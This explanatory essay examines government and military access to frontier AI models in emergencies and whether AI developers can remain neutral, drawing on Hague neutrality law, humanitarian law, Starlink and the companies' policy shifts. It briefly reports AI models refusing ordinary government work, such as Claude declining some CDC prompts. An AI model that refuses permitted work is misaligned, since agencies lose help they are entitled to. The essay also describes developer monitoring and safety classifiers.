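# Government and military access to frontier AI in emergencies, and whether AI developers can stay neutral

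## What emergency access and neutrality mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI and Google. Governments use these models for office work, intelligence analysis, military planning and defending computer networks, and increasingly want to use them in hurricanes, cyberattacks and wars. Emergency access is a government's use of a model in a disaster, attack or war on terms that differ from ordinary commercial use in speed, priority, scope or limits. People use "neutrality" more loosely, for several promises a company might make about whom it serves and for what purposes. A company can keep some of these promises while breaking others.

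A state that relies on a frontier model in an emergency has less control over it than over equipment it owns, such as rescue helicopters. A private company usually runs the model, replaces it every few months and can switch it off, and that company answers to the government of its home country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

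### How a government reaches a model

What a developer (a company that trains and supplies frontier models) can see, limit or withdraw depends mostly on where the model runs. If an agency uses the public interface (the same chat application or programming interface as any other customer), the developer holds nearly all the controls. It can filter requests, close an account or replace the model overnight. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect, in real time, activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes step in, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Limits that suit the general public can interfere with a public body's work. In 2025 a commercial Claude model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC),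 the US public health agency.

Another route is a government or classified cloud, a set of data centres that meets official security standards. Here the developer's control depends on the terms it negotiated. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes a cloud-only service behind a "safety stack" that OpenAI operates. The stack includes classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs, and OpenAI can update them while the service runs. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work with the government's users, and the company says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. Google accepted less control in its own classified deal that April. Axios's *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports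 that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request.

Many officials use the model through a contractor's software. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with the data analytics company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies, as SiliconANGLE (2025) recounted, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through such partners. Anthropic's technical role ends once it hands the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts and cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is in place. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The fear that a company will cut off its model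 during a crisis therefore applies to the public interface, and perhaps to a cloud on OpenAI's terms. It hardly applies to this route, although Anthropic can still withhold its next model.

A state may also hold a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it on its own machines. Some developers publish weights for anyone to download. They then can't see how the copies are used or take them back, and a skilled user can retrain a copy until its refusals weaken. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in 2025, describes such a case in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. She writes that OpenAI's open models turned up in a Pentagon trial of drone swarms, and that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the use would need to comply with the company's usage policy. OpenAI had little beyond that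 written policy to rely on.

### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

A usage policy is the developer's written rules on what customers may do with a model. As with other contract terms, the customer promises to comply, and the developer can object, renegotiate or withdraw if it learns of a breach. It may never learn of one when the customer gets the model through a contractor. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but no technical measures enforced those two exclusions.

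Contract wording can also undo the limits it appears to set on government use. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits from the developer. Google's Pentagon contract reportedly states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that the same document denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The restrictions therefore seem more like a statement of shared intention than a limit. Shoker makes the broader complaint that the companies' military policies are vague and often revised, which leaves their leaders room to decide later. In the drone trial, compliance depended on whether a tool that converts spoken orders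 into digital commands counts as helping to build a weapon.

For a model-level restriction, the developer trains the model to refuse a task whatever the contract says. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gives the example of Claude refusing to help make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude on a "constitution", a written set of principles on matters such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy. These restrictions apply through every access route, but a developer can loosen them for a particular customer by supplying a different version of the model, such as Claude Gov, which refuses less often when a user gives it classified material.

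In an emergency, a contract term and a trained refusal differ mainly in how long they take to lift. Someone with authority at the developer can waive a contract term in a phone call. To remove a trained refusal from Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, because it cannot patch Claude as a software firm patches a program. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before they approve it. The CDC's problem was milder, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix it, but a company email from the contract talks, which began in autumn 2025, still called it "almost resolved".

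In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, tried to draw this line in a standard clause. Under its *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's discretionary policies, but the vendor would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. Some refusals exist because a vendor has trained its policy into the weights, and the draft seemed to forbid those refusals without requiring the vendor to remove them. GSA dropped the rule in June, together with a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

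The two federal courts that heard Anthropic's case emphasized different parts of the distinction. The California judge stressed that Anthropic cannot access or change a copy of Claude after delivering it. The appeals judges in Washington stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped tasks for government users more than once. Both descriptions seem accurate, since Anthropic builds in the restrictions before delivery and cannot change them afterward.

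### Priority, compelled, tasked and joint use

Under priority access, the state gets the same product as other customers but is served first, for example when computing capacity runs short. The developer gives up little, and the other customers wait. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a similar arrangement, a voluntary preview in which the US government sees certain new models before their release and before any other partner. RUSI objects that the threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders cannot check the criteria.

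Compelled access means that the state uses legal force to obtain a model, or terms of use, that the developer has refused. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon already had Claude but wanted the two exclusions removed from its terms of use.

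In tasked use, the developer keeps the model, runs it on a job set by the state and returns the result. A coastguard might send a night's satellite images and get back a list of ships. Because the developer sees the whole task, it can keep a promise about excluded uses far more easily than on the contractor route. The drawback for the state is that it has to tell the developer what it is looking for.

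In joint use, two or more parties, such as a state and a developer or several states, share control over how a model is used. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement has elements of joint use, because the department chooses the tasks while OpenAI runs the filters and keeps cleared staff involved. A proposal that Under Secretary of War Emil Michael attributes to Anthropic would have gone further. In a court declaration, he says the company's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines. Michael took this as a claim to "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policies. Michael's reaction still points to the main military objection to joint use, which is that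 any party sharing control can refuse a use.

These categories overlap. A state could compel priority service, for instance, and a developer could offer tasked use with no law behind the request.

### Three promises called neutrality

In international law, neutrality is a status that states hold, with duties that apply in wartime. An AI company's neutrality commitment is a voluntary promise, and it can mean three things.

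A company may promise not to take sides between states. *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, by the campaign group Privacy International, suggests that some technology firms may have thought they could serve the US government out of patriotism and stay neutral in their services to other governments. The group doubts that such relationships would ever run smoothly.

Equal terms for users everywhere is a separate promise to offer the same product on the same conditions, whatever the customer's country. Microsoft came close to promising this when it told Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe. A company can only partly control whether it keeps such a promise. In June 2026 Anthropic faced an order to discriminate by nationality and withdrew the two models from everyone. This treated Americans and foreigners alike, but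 left both without access to the models.

The remaining promise is to take no part in warfare. OpenAI prohibited all military use when Shoker joined in 2021 and changed the rule in 2024. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, reports that Google and Meta have also lifted earlier bans and that smaller states can now license such models for their armed forces. Anthropic's two exclusions are much narrower than a ban. A company that supplies a military with planning and intelligence tools takes part in warfare, even if it rules out autonomous weapons.

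A company that licensed the same model at the same price to two armies at war with each other would take no side and offer equal terms, yet it would be deeply involved in the war. Anthropic has chosen almost the reverse. In its statement of 26 February 2026, Anthropic described Claude's wide use across the Pentagon and said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It openly takes a side and offers unequal terms, but there is a short list of things it will not do even for the side it has chosen.

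### Four test cases

Four cases, A to D, show how the promises differ. The cases vary in how much time there is and how close the work comes to fighting.

Case A is a hurricane. Emergency managers want a model to compare aerial images from before and after landfall, sort calls for help, translate warnings and plan supply routes. Forecasts usually give a few days' notice, but once the storm has hit, answers are most useful within hours. This urgency puts the developer's promise of equal terms at risk. Giving one government priority delays other customers, and if the storm crosses a border, the neighbouring state may ask for the same service at the same time. A strict ban on military users would also hinder rescues, since soldiers do much of the rescuing.

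Case B is a cyberattack on hospitals and the power grid. The model has to read system logs, work out how the intruders got in, and write and test repairs for many machines. Containment takes minutes to hours if it goes well, and repair takes days or weeks. Attackers can use the same skill to find weaknesses, so developers restrict access to it. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which deployed its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work with selected partners. Choosing those partners again raises the question of equal terms. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which announces a white paper, describes the foreign user's worry that attackers and defenders both rely more and more on frontier AI, while Washington has shown that it can order a model out of service. If the attacker is a state, the promise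 not to take sides also applies, and a request to disable the attacker's own servers would also involve the promise about warfare.

Case C is a missile attack on the developer's home country. The state may want a model to merge radar and satellite reports and advise commanders or, at the extreme, to pick targets for interceptors and fire them without a human decision. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and shorter-range missiles take much less. That is too little time to renegotiate a contract or train a new model, and even a phone call for permission takes minutes that commanders may not have. The parties therefore have to agree beforehand on the limits of use and on where the model will run. A cloud-only agreement like OpenAI's keeps the model off "edge" devices, the hardware in the field where an autonomous weapon would need it. The promise to take no part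 in warfare is hardest to keep in this case, because the use is defensive and a refusal could lead to deaths at home. Few people would expect the company to be neutral between its own country and the attacker.

Case D is a war abroad in which one side, an ally of the home country, asks for help with intelligence analysis, translation, logistics, network defence and perhaps lists of targets. The developer may have days or weeks to answer the first request. The need then lasts for months or years, and the ally comes to depend on the model. In this case, the promise not to take sides is most at risk, followed closely by the promise about warfare.

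However, the developer may not get to decide. After the June order, The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* (2026) warned that frontier models were becoming guarded national assets, closed even to trusted allies. This matters to allies because, as the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* argues, getting the best models "with the least delay" strengthens defence and deterrence. An ally that used the public interface could lose access in the middle of a war if the developer or the developer's government cut it off. Giving the ally a copy of the weights would remove that danger, but the developer could then no longer check whether the ally kept to any limits.

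## Rules of neutrality for states, relief agencies and technology companies

The law of neutrality sets out what warring and neutral states owe each other. Most of its written rules date from October 1907, when governments at The Hague signed one convention for war on land and another for war at sea. The land treaty, *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), has several articles on arms exports and telegraph companies, which are the closest that older law comes to rules for an AI developer.

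The treaty covers only wars between states, so among the four test cases it matters mainly for the war abroad (case D). A hurricane is not a war, and neither is a cyberattack on hospitals and the power grid unless it is part of one. A country fighting off a missile attack is a belligerent, meaning a party to the war, so it has no neutrality for its companies to rely on.

Lawyers disagree about how far the rules of neutrality are still binding. The UN Charter of 1945 outlawed the use of force against other states, and some writers conclude that outsiders may now help the victim of an attack. The United States holds a version of this view, known as qualified neutrality. Tang (2026), in *Mandatory Neutrality Law in Contemporary Perspective*, argues instead that every state outside a war must be neutral by default, even if it thinks one side is fighting illegally, unless a duty under the Charter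 takes precedence or another recognised legal justification applies. Many governments have sent weapons to Ukraine, which counts against this stricter reading. Austria, Ireland and Malta, however, abstained from an EU decision to fund lethal aid to Ukraine, citing their neutrality, which supports it.

### Arms supplies and private trade

Article 6 of the naval treaty, *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers in Naval War* (1907), bans a neutral state from supplying a warring state, directly or indirectly, with warships, ammunition or war material of any kind. Tang argues that the ban also applies to land war. Under Article 7 of both the naval and land war conventions, a neutral state need not stop private exports of arms or anything else useful to an army. Switzerland could therefore let a private gunmaker sell rifles to either side, but could not supply them itself.

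Under this approach, a neutral government that ran a frontier model on its own servers and passed the results to one army would be supplying that army. A private developer that sold the same army a subscription would be engaging in trade, which its government could allow. Information can count as supply. During the First World War, two Swiss colonels regularly passed their army's daily intelligence briefings to the Central Powers, and a Swiss military court found that this breached neutrality, although it thought the advantage might be only formal.

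It is less clear whether a general-purpose model is war material. Switzerland's War Material Act covers equipment designed or modified for combat that civilians do not generally use. That definition excludes a commercial chatbot but would probably cover a version tuned to pick targets. Tang would classify an item by its effect on the fighting, whatever its type, which would include AI tools for aiming drones, running supply chains or analysing battlefield data. Two specialists in cyber law, Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt, disagree about malware, which they treat as a form of communication, partly because a neutral state can hardly pick out the relevant data packets as they cross its networks. Tang replies that a duty doesn't disappear because it is hard to enforce. The practical objection is weaker for a hosted AI model, because the developer can screen customers' requests.

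The analogy is also weak because Article 7 assumes a government that stays out of the trade. Tang reads the article as protecting a state that does nothing about the supply, but not one that promotes it or takes part in it. Ordinary export licensing does not count as taking part. But the US government previews new models before release, and in June 2026 it ordered a company to withdraw two of them from foreigners. When a government controls access this closely, a sale to an ally at war starts to look like official help. States have usually let trade with both sides continue as it was before the war, so an ally that already had a subscription could probably keep it. Priority access granted to one side after the fighting began would be harder to defend.

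### Telegraph lines and equal treatment

Under Article 8, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables or wireless equipment, whether the state or a company owns them. But Article 3 forbids belligerents to build a wireless station on neutral soil to communicate with their forces. It also forbids them to use a station they built there before the war for purely military purposes and never opened to the public.

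This old distinction fits the ways of accessing a frontier model fairly well. The public interface resembles the public telegraph office, and a closed military copy of the model running in a neutral country's data centre resembles the forbidden station. Several governments draw a similar line for computer networks, according to *Neutrality*, a survey of national positions by CCDCOE, a NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The Czech Republic accepts military use of open networks such as the internet if the neutral country suffers no harm, but says a neutral state may not let a belligerent use other digital infrastructure on its territory for military purposes. The United States generally considers it lawful for belligerents to use publicly available communications infrastructure. Denmark assumes that they may not use infrastructure on neutral territory for acts of war.

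However, a telegraph company carried messages that other people had written, whereas a frontier model produces the content itself, such as by finding a ship in a satellite image or drafting a supply plan. Supplying a model is closer to lending an army an analyst than to renting it a telegraph line. An AI developer also knows more about how its service is used. Austria limits a neutral state's duty to stop abuse of its networks, because constant monitoring would be excessive and might violate human rights, but it expects the state to act on what it knows or should know. AI developers already monitor their public services for harmful use, so they can't easily plead ignorance.

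Article 9 comes closest to governing corporate behaviour. It requires a neutral state to apply any restriction on arms exports or the use of cables impartially to both sides, and to ensure that private owners of telegraph, telephone and wireless equipment do the same. Italy and the Netherlands extend this rule to cyberspace, holding that a neutral state may not open its computer systems to one side and close them to the other. If the United States stayed out of a war but barred only one of the two armies from using American AI models, it would break that rule.

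The impartiality rule for private owners covers communications companies but not arms makers, so much depends on which of the two an AI developer more closely resembles. A developer that counts as an arms maker can refuse one side and serve the other without compromising its home government's neutrality. If it counts as a communications company, a neutral home government would have to make it treat both sides alike. A policy such as Anthropic's refusal to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party could then become a legal problem in any war where China was a party and the United States was not. No government appears to apply the article to AI in this way. Its drafters had in mind a few cable companies that offered everyone the same service, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to fit that description.

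### Neutral citizens and what they may sell

Articles 16 and 17 concern private persons. Under Article 16, nationals of a state outside the war are neutral. Under Article 17, they lose that protection if they commit hostile acts against one side or act in favour of the other, above all by enlisting. Even then, the side they acted against may not treat them more severely than it would treat an enemy national for the same act.

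Article 18 lists two things that do not count as favouring a side. One is selling supplies or making loans, provided the seller does not live in territory held by the other party and the goods do not come from there. The other is service in police or civil administration. An engineer whose company sells model access to a foreign army would seem to fall under the first exception, and one who helps a government at war run its hospitals or pay pensions would fall under the second.

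These exceptions suit a sale that ends at delivery. A developer that continually performs tasks for an army is providing a service, and the only services the convention exempts are police and civil ones. Under OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon, security-cleared company engineers work alongside military users. If the customer were a foreign army at war, this work would be hard to describe as furnishing supplies. Cloud computing also makes the rule about where goods come from harder to apply, because a provider may answer a single request from servers in several countries.

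### How the Red Cross uses the word

Relief agencies define neutrality more strictly. The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement made it a fundamental principle in 1965, promising not to take sides in hostilities or in political, racial, religious or ideological controversies. The stated purpose of neutrality is to keep everyone's confidence. A separate principle, impartiality, requires the movement to help people according to need alone.

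Confidence matters because the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works in war zones, cannot force its way in. To visit prisoners or bring medicine across a front line, it needs the consent of whoever holds the territory, and a commander who suspects its staff of informing for the enemy will turn them back. ICRC's *Humanitarian action in the digital age* gives this as a reason for guarding data closely and choosing technologies and partners carefully. In 2022, intruders broke into the organisation's records on missing people, detainees and children separated from their families.

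A neutral state can keep its status by doing nothing, but a relief agency has to offer help to both sides, and both have to believe that it isn't working for the other. An AI developer could partly imitate a relief agency by offering both sides the same tool for protecting hospital networks and refusing to help either with the fighting. It would still struggle to be believed, because an army at war with a US ally has good reason to suspect an American company that holds Pentagon contracts and must obey US government orders, however honestly the company behaves. A relief agency that used such a company's model to process its files could come under the same suspicion.

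In the hurricane case, where no one is fighting, the humanitarian rule gives a clearer answer than the Hague law. If the storm crosses a border and computing capacity runs short, help should go first to the people in greatest need, whereas a priority contract would send it first to whoever had signed.

### The "digital Switzerland" and the war in Ukraine

Technology companies began using the language of neutrality in February 2017, when Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for a Digital Geneva Convention at a security conference in San Francisco. Governments would promise not to attack civilian infrastructure or technology companies in peacetime, and would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them. An independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and name those responsible. Smith said the industry should become a trusted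 and neutral "digital Switzerland" that would help customers everywhere defend themselves but would not help anyone attack.

No such treaty followed, but the industry made its own commitments in April 2018, when 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. Google, Amazon and Apple did not sign. The signatories promised to protect all their customers and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. This was narrower than Swiss neutrality because it ruled out certain attacks but did not require the companies to treat two warring states alike.

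The difference became important in February 2022. Hours before Russian missiles struck Ukraine, Microsoft detected new destructive malware on Ukrainian systems and warned the government in Kyiv. It continued to send warnings, and in March it stopped new sales in Russia. That June it wrote that technology companies had a heightened responsibility to help defend a country under attack. Amazon also helped Ukraine by moving essential government data into its cloud, as Tang recounts. The head of Palantir said its software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, according to The Record's *Red Cross says tech companies should protect civilians during conflicts*.

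Microsoft could say that it had kept its word, because it had promised to defend its customers and Ukraine was a customer under attack. But a company that shares intelligence with one side's government and stops selling to the other is harder to describe as a Switzerland. Tang also doubts that defensive help stays defensive, because a warning about an attacker's methods can show the victim how to strike back, and pieces of harmless-looking information can together identify a target. Tang concludes that the US government probably violated neutrality law by endorsing and coordinating Microsoft's work. That conclusion depends on the stricter view of neutrality and on counting cyber intelligence as war material, and many lawyers accept neither. A senior US defence official said that Microsoft's information had directly affected the course of the war.

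### Starlink near Crimea

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, switched on its Starlink satellite internet service over Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion, after a Ukrainian minister publicly asked for it. Soldiers came to depend on it. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, steered using Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection before they reached the ships.

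Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published a year later, originally said that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on, and that he had refused an emergency request from Ukraine to activate it because SpaceX would otherwise have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". Isaacson accepted the correction. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, answered that the spared ships later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive around Kherson, in the same month as the Crimea request. SpaceX called that report inaccurate.

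Even by Musk's account, a private owner decided during an operation whether a military attack could go ahead. His refusal was closer to a usage limit than to neutrality, since SpaceX went on serving one army and offered the other nothing. Anthropic later wrote similar exclusions into its Pentagon terms, but the Ukrainians seem not to have known exactly where Musk's limit applied. Starlink is also wireless equipment in the plain sense of the Hague treaty, so the analogy with Article 9 is close. On a strict reading, the United States, if it counted as neutral, should have made SpaceX treat both armies alike. I know of no government that argued for this.

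In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine but withheld the details. Such a contract can specify in advance where a service will work and who may change that. Case D requires the same precaution, because an ally needs to know an AI system's limits before planning an operation around them.

### When staff and data centres become targets

A company that helps one side also takes on physical risks. International humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, protects civilians and civilian property from attack. Technology workers and data centres normally count as civilian, but both can lose this protection, and the tests for people and buildings differ.

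Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation, all of which must be met. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction among the people and objects the law protects. It must cause that harm directly, or form an integral part of a specific operation that does. And it must be specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. An attacker has to judge this last condition from objectively verifiable facts. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, applies these conditions to technology firms. Staff who share warnings about cyber threats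 remain protected if they do so to protect civilian systems, but might not if they do so to protect a military target. Making and selling cyber tools, like working in an arms factory, does not count as direct participation.

Training a frontier model and selling it to an army should therefore leave the developer's staff protected. An engineer has a weaker claim to protection if they sit with military users and adjust the system for a particular strike, or if they defend an army's network during a battle, as a developer might in case B if the cyberattack were part of a war. Protection returns when the person stops taking an active part in the fighting, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must presume that they are. If an engineer starts an autonomous agent and goes home, the sensible reading is that the engineer has stopped participating even though the agent is still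 working. The computers running the agent may not be protected.

A building or server, whoever owns it, becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. After strikes on Amazon's cloud data centres, ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argued that there is a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it materially sustains intelligence processing, operational planning or AI-enabled targeting. Armies buy frontier models for similar uses.

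Greipl and colleagues point out that digital networks have so much spare capacity that traffic can often move elsewhere at once. Bombing one site may then bring no definite advantage, which would make the attack unlawful. This may protect frontier AI less than ordinary web traffic, because the largest models need specialised chips and a classified version may run at only a few approved sites. An attacker must also weigh the foreseeable harm to civilians, including indirect harm such as a hospital losing records stored on the same servers. If the data centre is in a country outside the war, the UN Charter's limits on the use of force also apply.

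The ICRC's advice to companies has been fairly steady. In 2023 it urged them to prevent or minimise military use of their civilian services, to warn employees of the risks, and to keep military and civilian infrastructure physically or technically apart. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) asks governments to take steps towards the same separation where feasible. Greipl and colleagues acknowledge that separation costs money and is sometimes technically impossible. Some of it also has to be in place before a war starts. A classified cloud already provides part of this separation. But an attack on a server that only soldiers use is easier to justify, and on neutral soil such a server looks more like the forbidden wireless station than the public telegraph. Separation protects a developer's civilian customers but may therefore weaken the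 developer's claim to be running an ordinary public service.

Humanitarian law places few duties on companies themselves, but it binds their staff and obliges states to prevent violations by people under their authority. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, fill some of the gap, though they are not legally binding. They ask companies to carry out due diligence, which means identifying the harm their business may do to people, preventing or reducing it, and accounting publicly for how they dealt with it. In a conflict, the UN expects heightened due diligence, which also examines how a company's presence affects the conflict. An AI developer has to do most of this work before delivery. Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude to do, so it has little chance of discovering harm later.

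### Whether a technology company can be neutral at all

Marwa Fatafta of the digital rights group Access Now says that technology companies are never neutral in armed conflicts. In a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #255 Update Required*, she said they contribute to harm by directly violating rights through censorship, supplying armed forces with technology, and copying the discriminatory policies of states. One of her examples was Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli military.

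Selling to everyone would not answer this criticism. Nvidia's chips are in both Russian drones and American fighter jets, according to *When algorithms go to war* by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, and few people would call that neutral. A company that leaves a war zone may also hurt the side that relied on it more. And the home government of a company that makes a general-purpose model can favour some customers and cut off others, whatever the company has promised.

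The opposing argument is that neutrality depends on conduct. If every effect on a war destroyed neutrality, the telegraph companies of 1907 would not have been neutral, and a relief agency whose food parcels free up an army's budget would not be neutral either. The law is less strict than that, since it permits private trade with belligerents, and humanitarian law protects a company's staff and buildings until they exceed fairly definite limits. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI treat technology firms as civilian by default and advise them on limiting the risks, which would make little sense if every firm were already a combatant.

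Some organisations did hold to a neutral rule in 2022. Ukraine asked ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet addresses, to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, stayed in Russia because it thought Russians needed more access to the internet, although it also gave Ukrainian institutions extra protection. Neutrality was easier for ICANN than it would be for a frontier AI developer, because ICANN runs one narrow service that works the same way for everybody and could refuse Ukraine without doing anything for the Russian army. A frontier developer produces different work for each customer. It can promise equal terms for a particular service, such as repairing hospital networks, and perhaps keep that promise in a war, but it can hardly promise the same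 for the whole model once an army is using it to plan attacks.

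## How AI developers moved from bans on military use to defence contracts, 2023 to 2025

At the start of 2024, OpenAI and Meta prohibited military use of their models, while Google and Anthropic had narrower rules about weapons. By July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI all had Pentagon agreements, and Meta had opened its models to defence agencies in the United States and four allied countries. No law required the companies to make these changes, and they made most of them through short edits to public web pages.

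### The rules at the start of 2024

OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covered a model whose weights anyone could download, banned "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Read literally, both policies would have barred an army engineer from using the models to plan supply routes after a hurricane (case A). But both bans came under headings about physical harm, so a lenient reader might have allowed relief work.

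In 2018, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". In the same statement, it said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The Pentagon and Google had launched Project Maven in 2017 to recognise targets in battlefield data, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. Google called its share of the software "non-offensive", but Shoker regards that description as a public-relations stunt.

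Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) did not ban military customers, but it prohibited designing or using weapons. Its clause on tracking people listed "battlefield management applications" alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. The policy also prohibited most police work, and only American police could use its exceptions for office tasks and missing-person searches. Anthropic therefore had different terms for different countries before it had any defence contract.

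Only two of the four companies had promised to stay out of warfare. Any appearance of neutrality between states came mostly from how the companies described their missions. OpenAI wanted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work, to benefit "all of humanity". In 2023 Manyika, Dean and colleagues at Google wrote of improving the "lives of people everywhere". Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, argues that this universal language was always partly political positioning, which let the companies operate as supposedly neutral global actors and reassured the public that AI would stay under civilian control.

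None of these statements covered what a company would do if two countries it served went to war. A company can promise to benefit everyone and still help one army if it believes that strengthening that army benefits everyone, and OpenAI later made almost exactly this argument.

### OpenAI deletes "military and warfare"

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI published a rewritten policy that prohibited users from harming themselves or others, gave developing or using weapons as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. The company did not announce that it had deleted its ban on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the change two days later. In its changelog, OpenAI wrote only that it had made the policies "clearer" and added more service-specific guidance.

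Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He later said OpenAI wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a statement carried by Verdict, OpenAI said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses would have allowed such work.

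That is a fair point about the DARPA project, which aimed to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. Such work would be useful preparation for a cyberattack like case B. But OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity. Instead, it deleted the whole phrase, which opened the way to logistics, procurement, intelligence summaries and nearly everything else an army does apart from developing and using weapons.

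Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new wording left room to support military operations as long as nobody was developing weapons in a narrow sense. She called it "disingenuous" to contribute to a war-fighting platform while claiming no part in its weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, objected that the policy now emphasised legality over safety, and that biased and inaccurate language models would make military operations less precise and lead to more civilian deaths. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, asked how OpenAI would enforce such vague language.

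OpenAI's ban on military use may have had little practical effect. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and American military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. But the ban was OpenAI's only public promise to stay out of warfare, and the company dropped it 17 months before its first large Pentagon contract.

### Anthropic's exceptions for selected governments

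Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective from 6 June, kept the bans on weapons and battlefield management. But it now allowed the company, in a contract with a government customer, to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

In a post that month, Anthropic said that "carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. The restrictions on disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. The exception applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's risk scale, so extending it to a more dangerous model would need a new decision.

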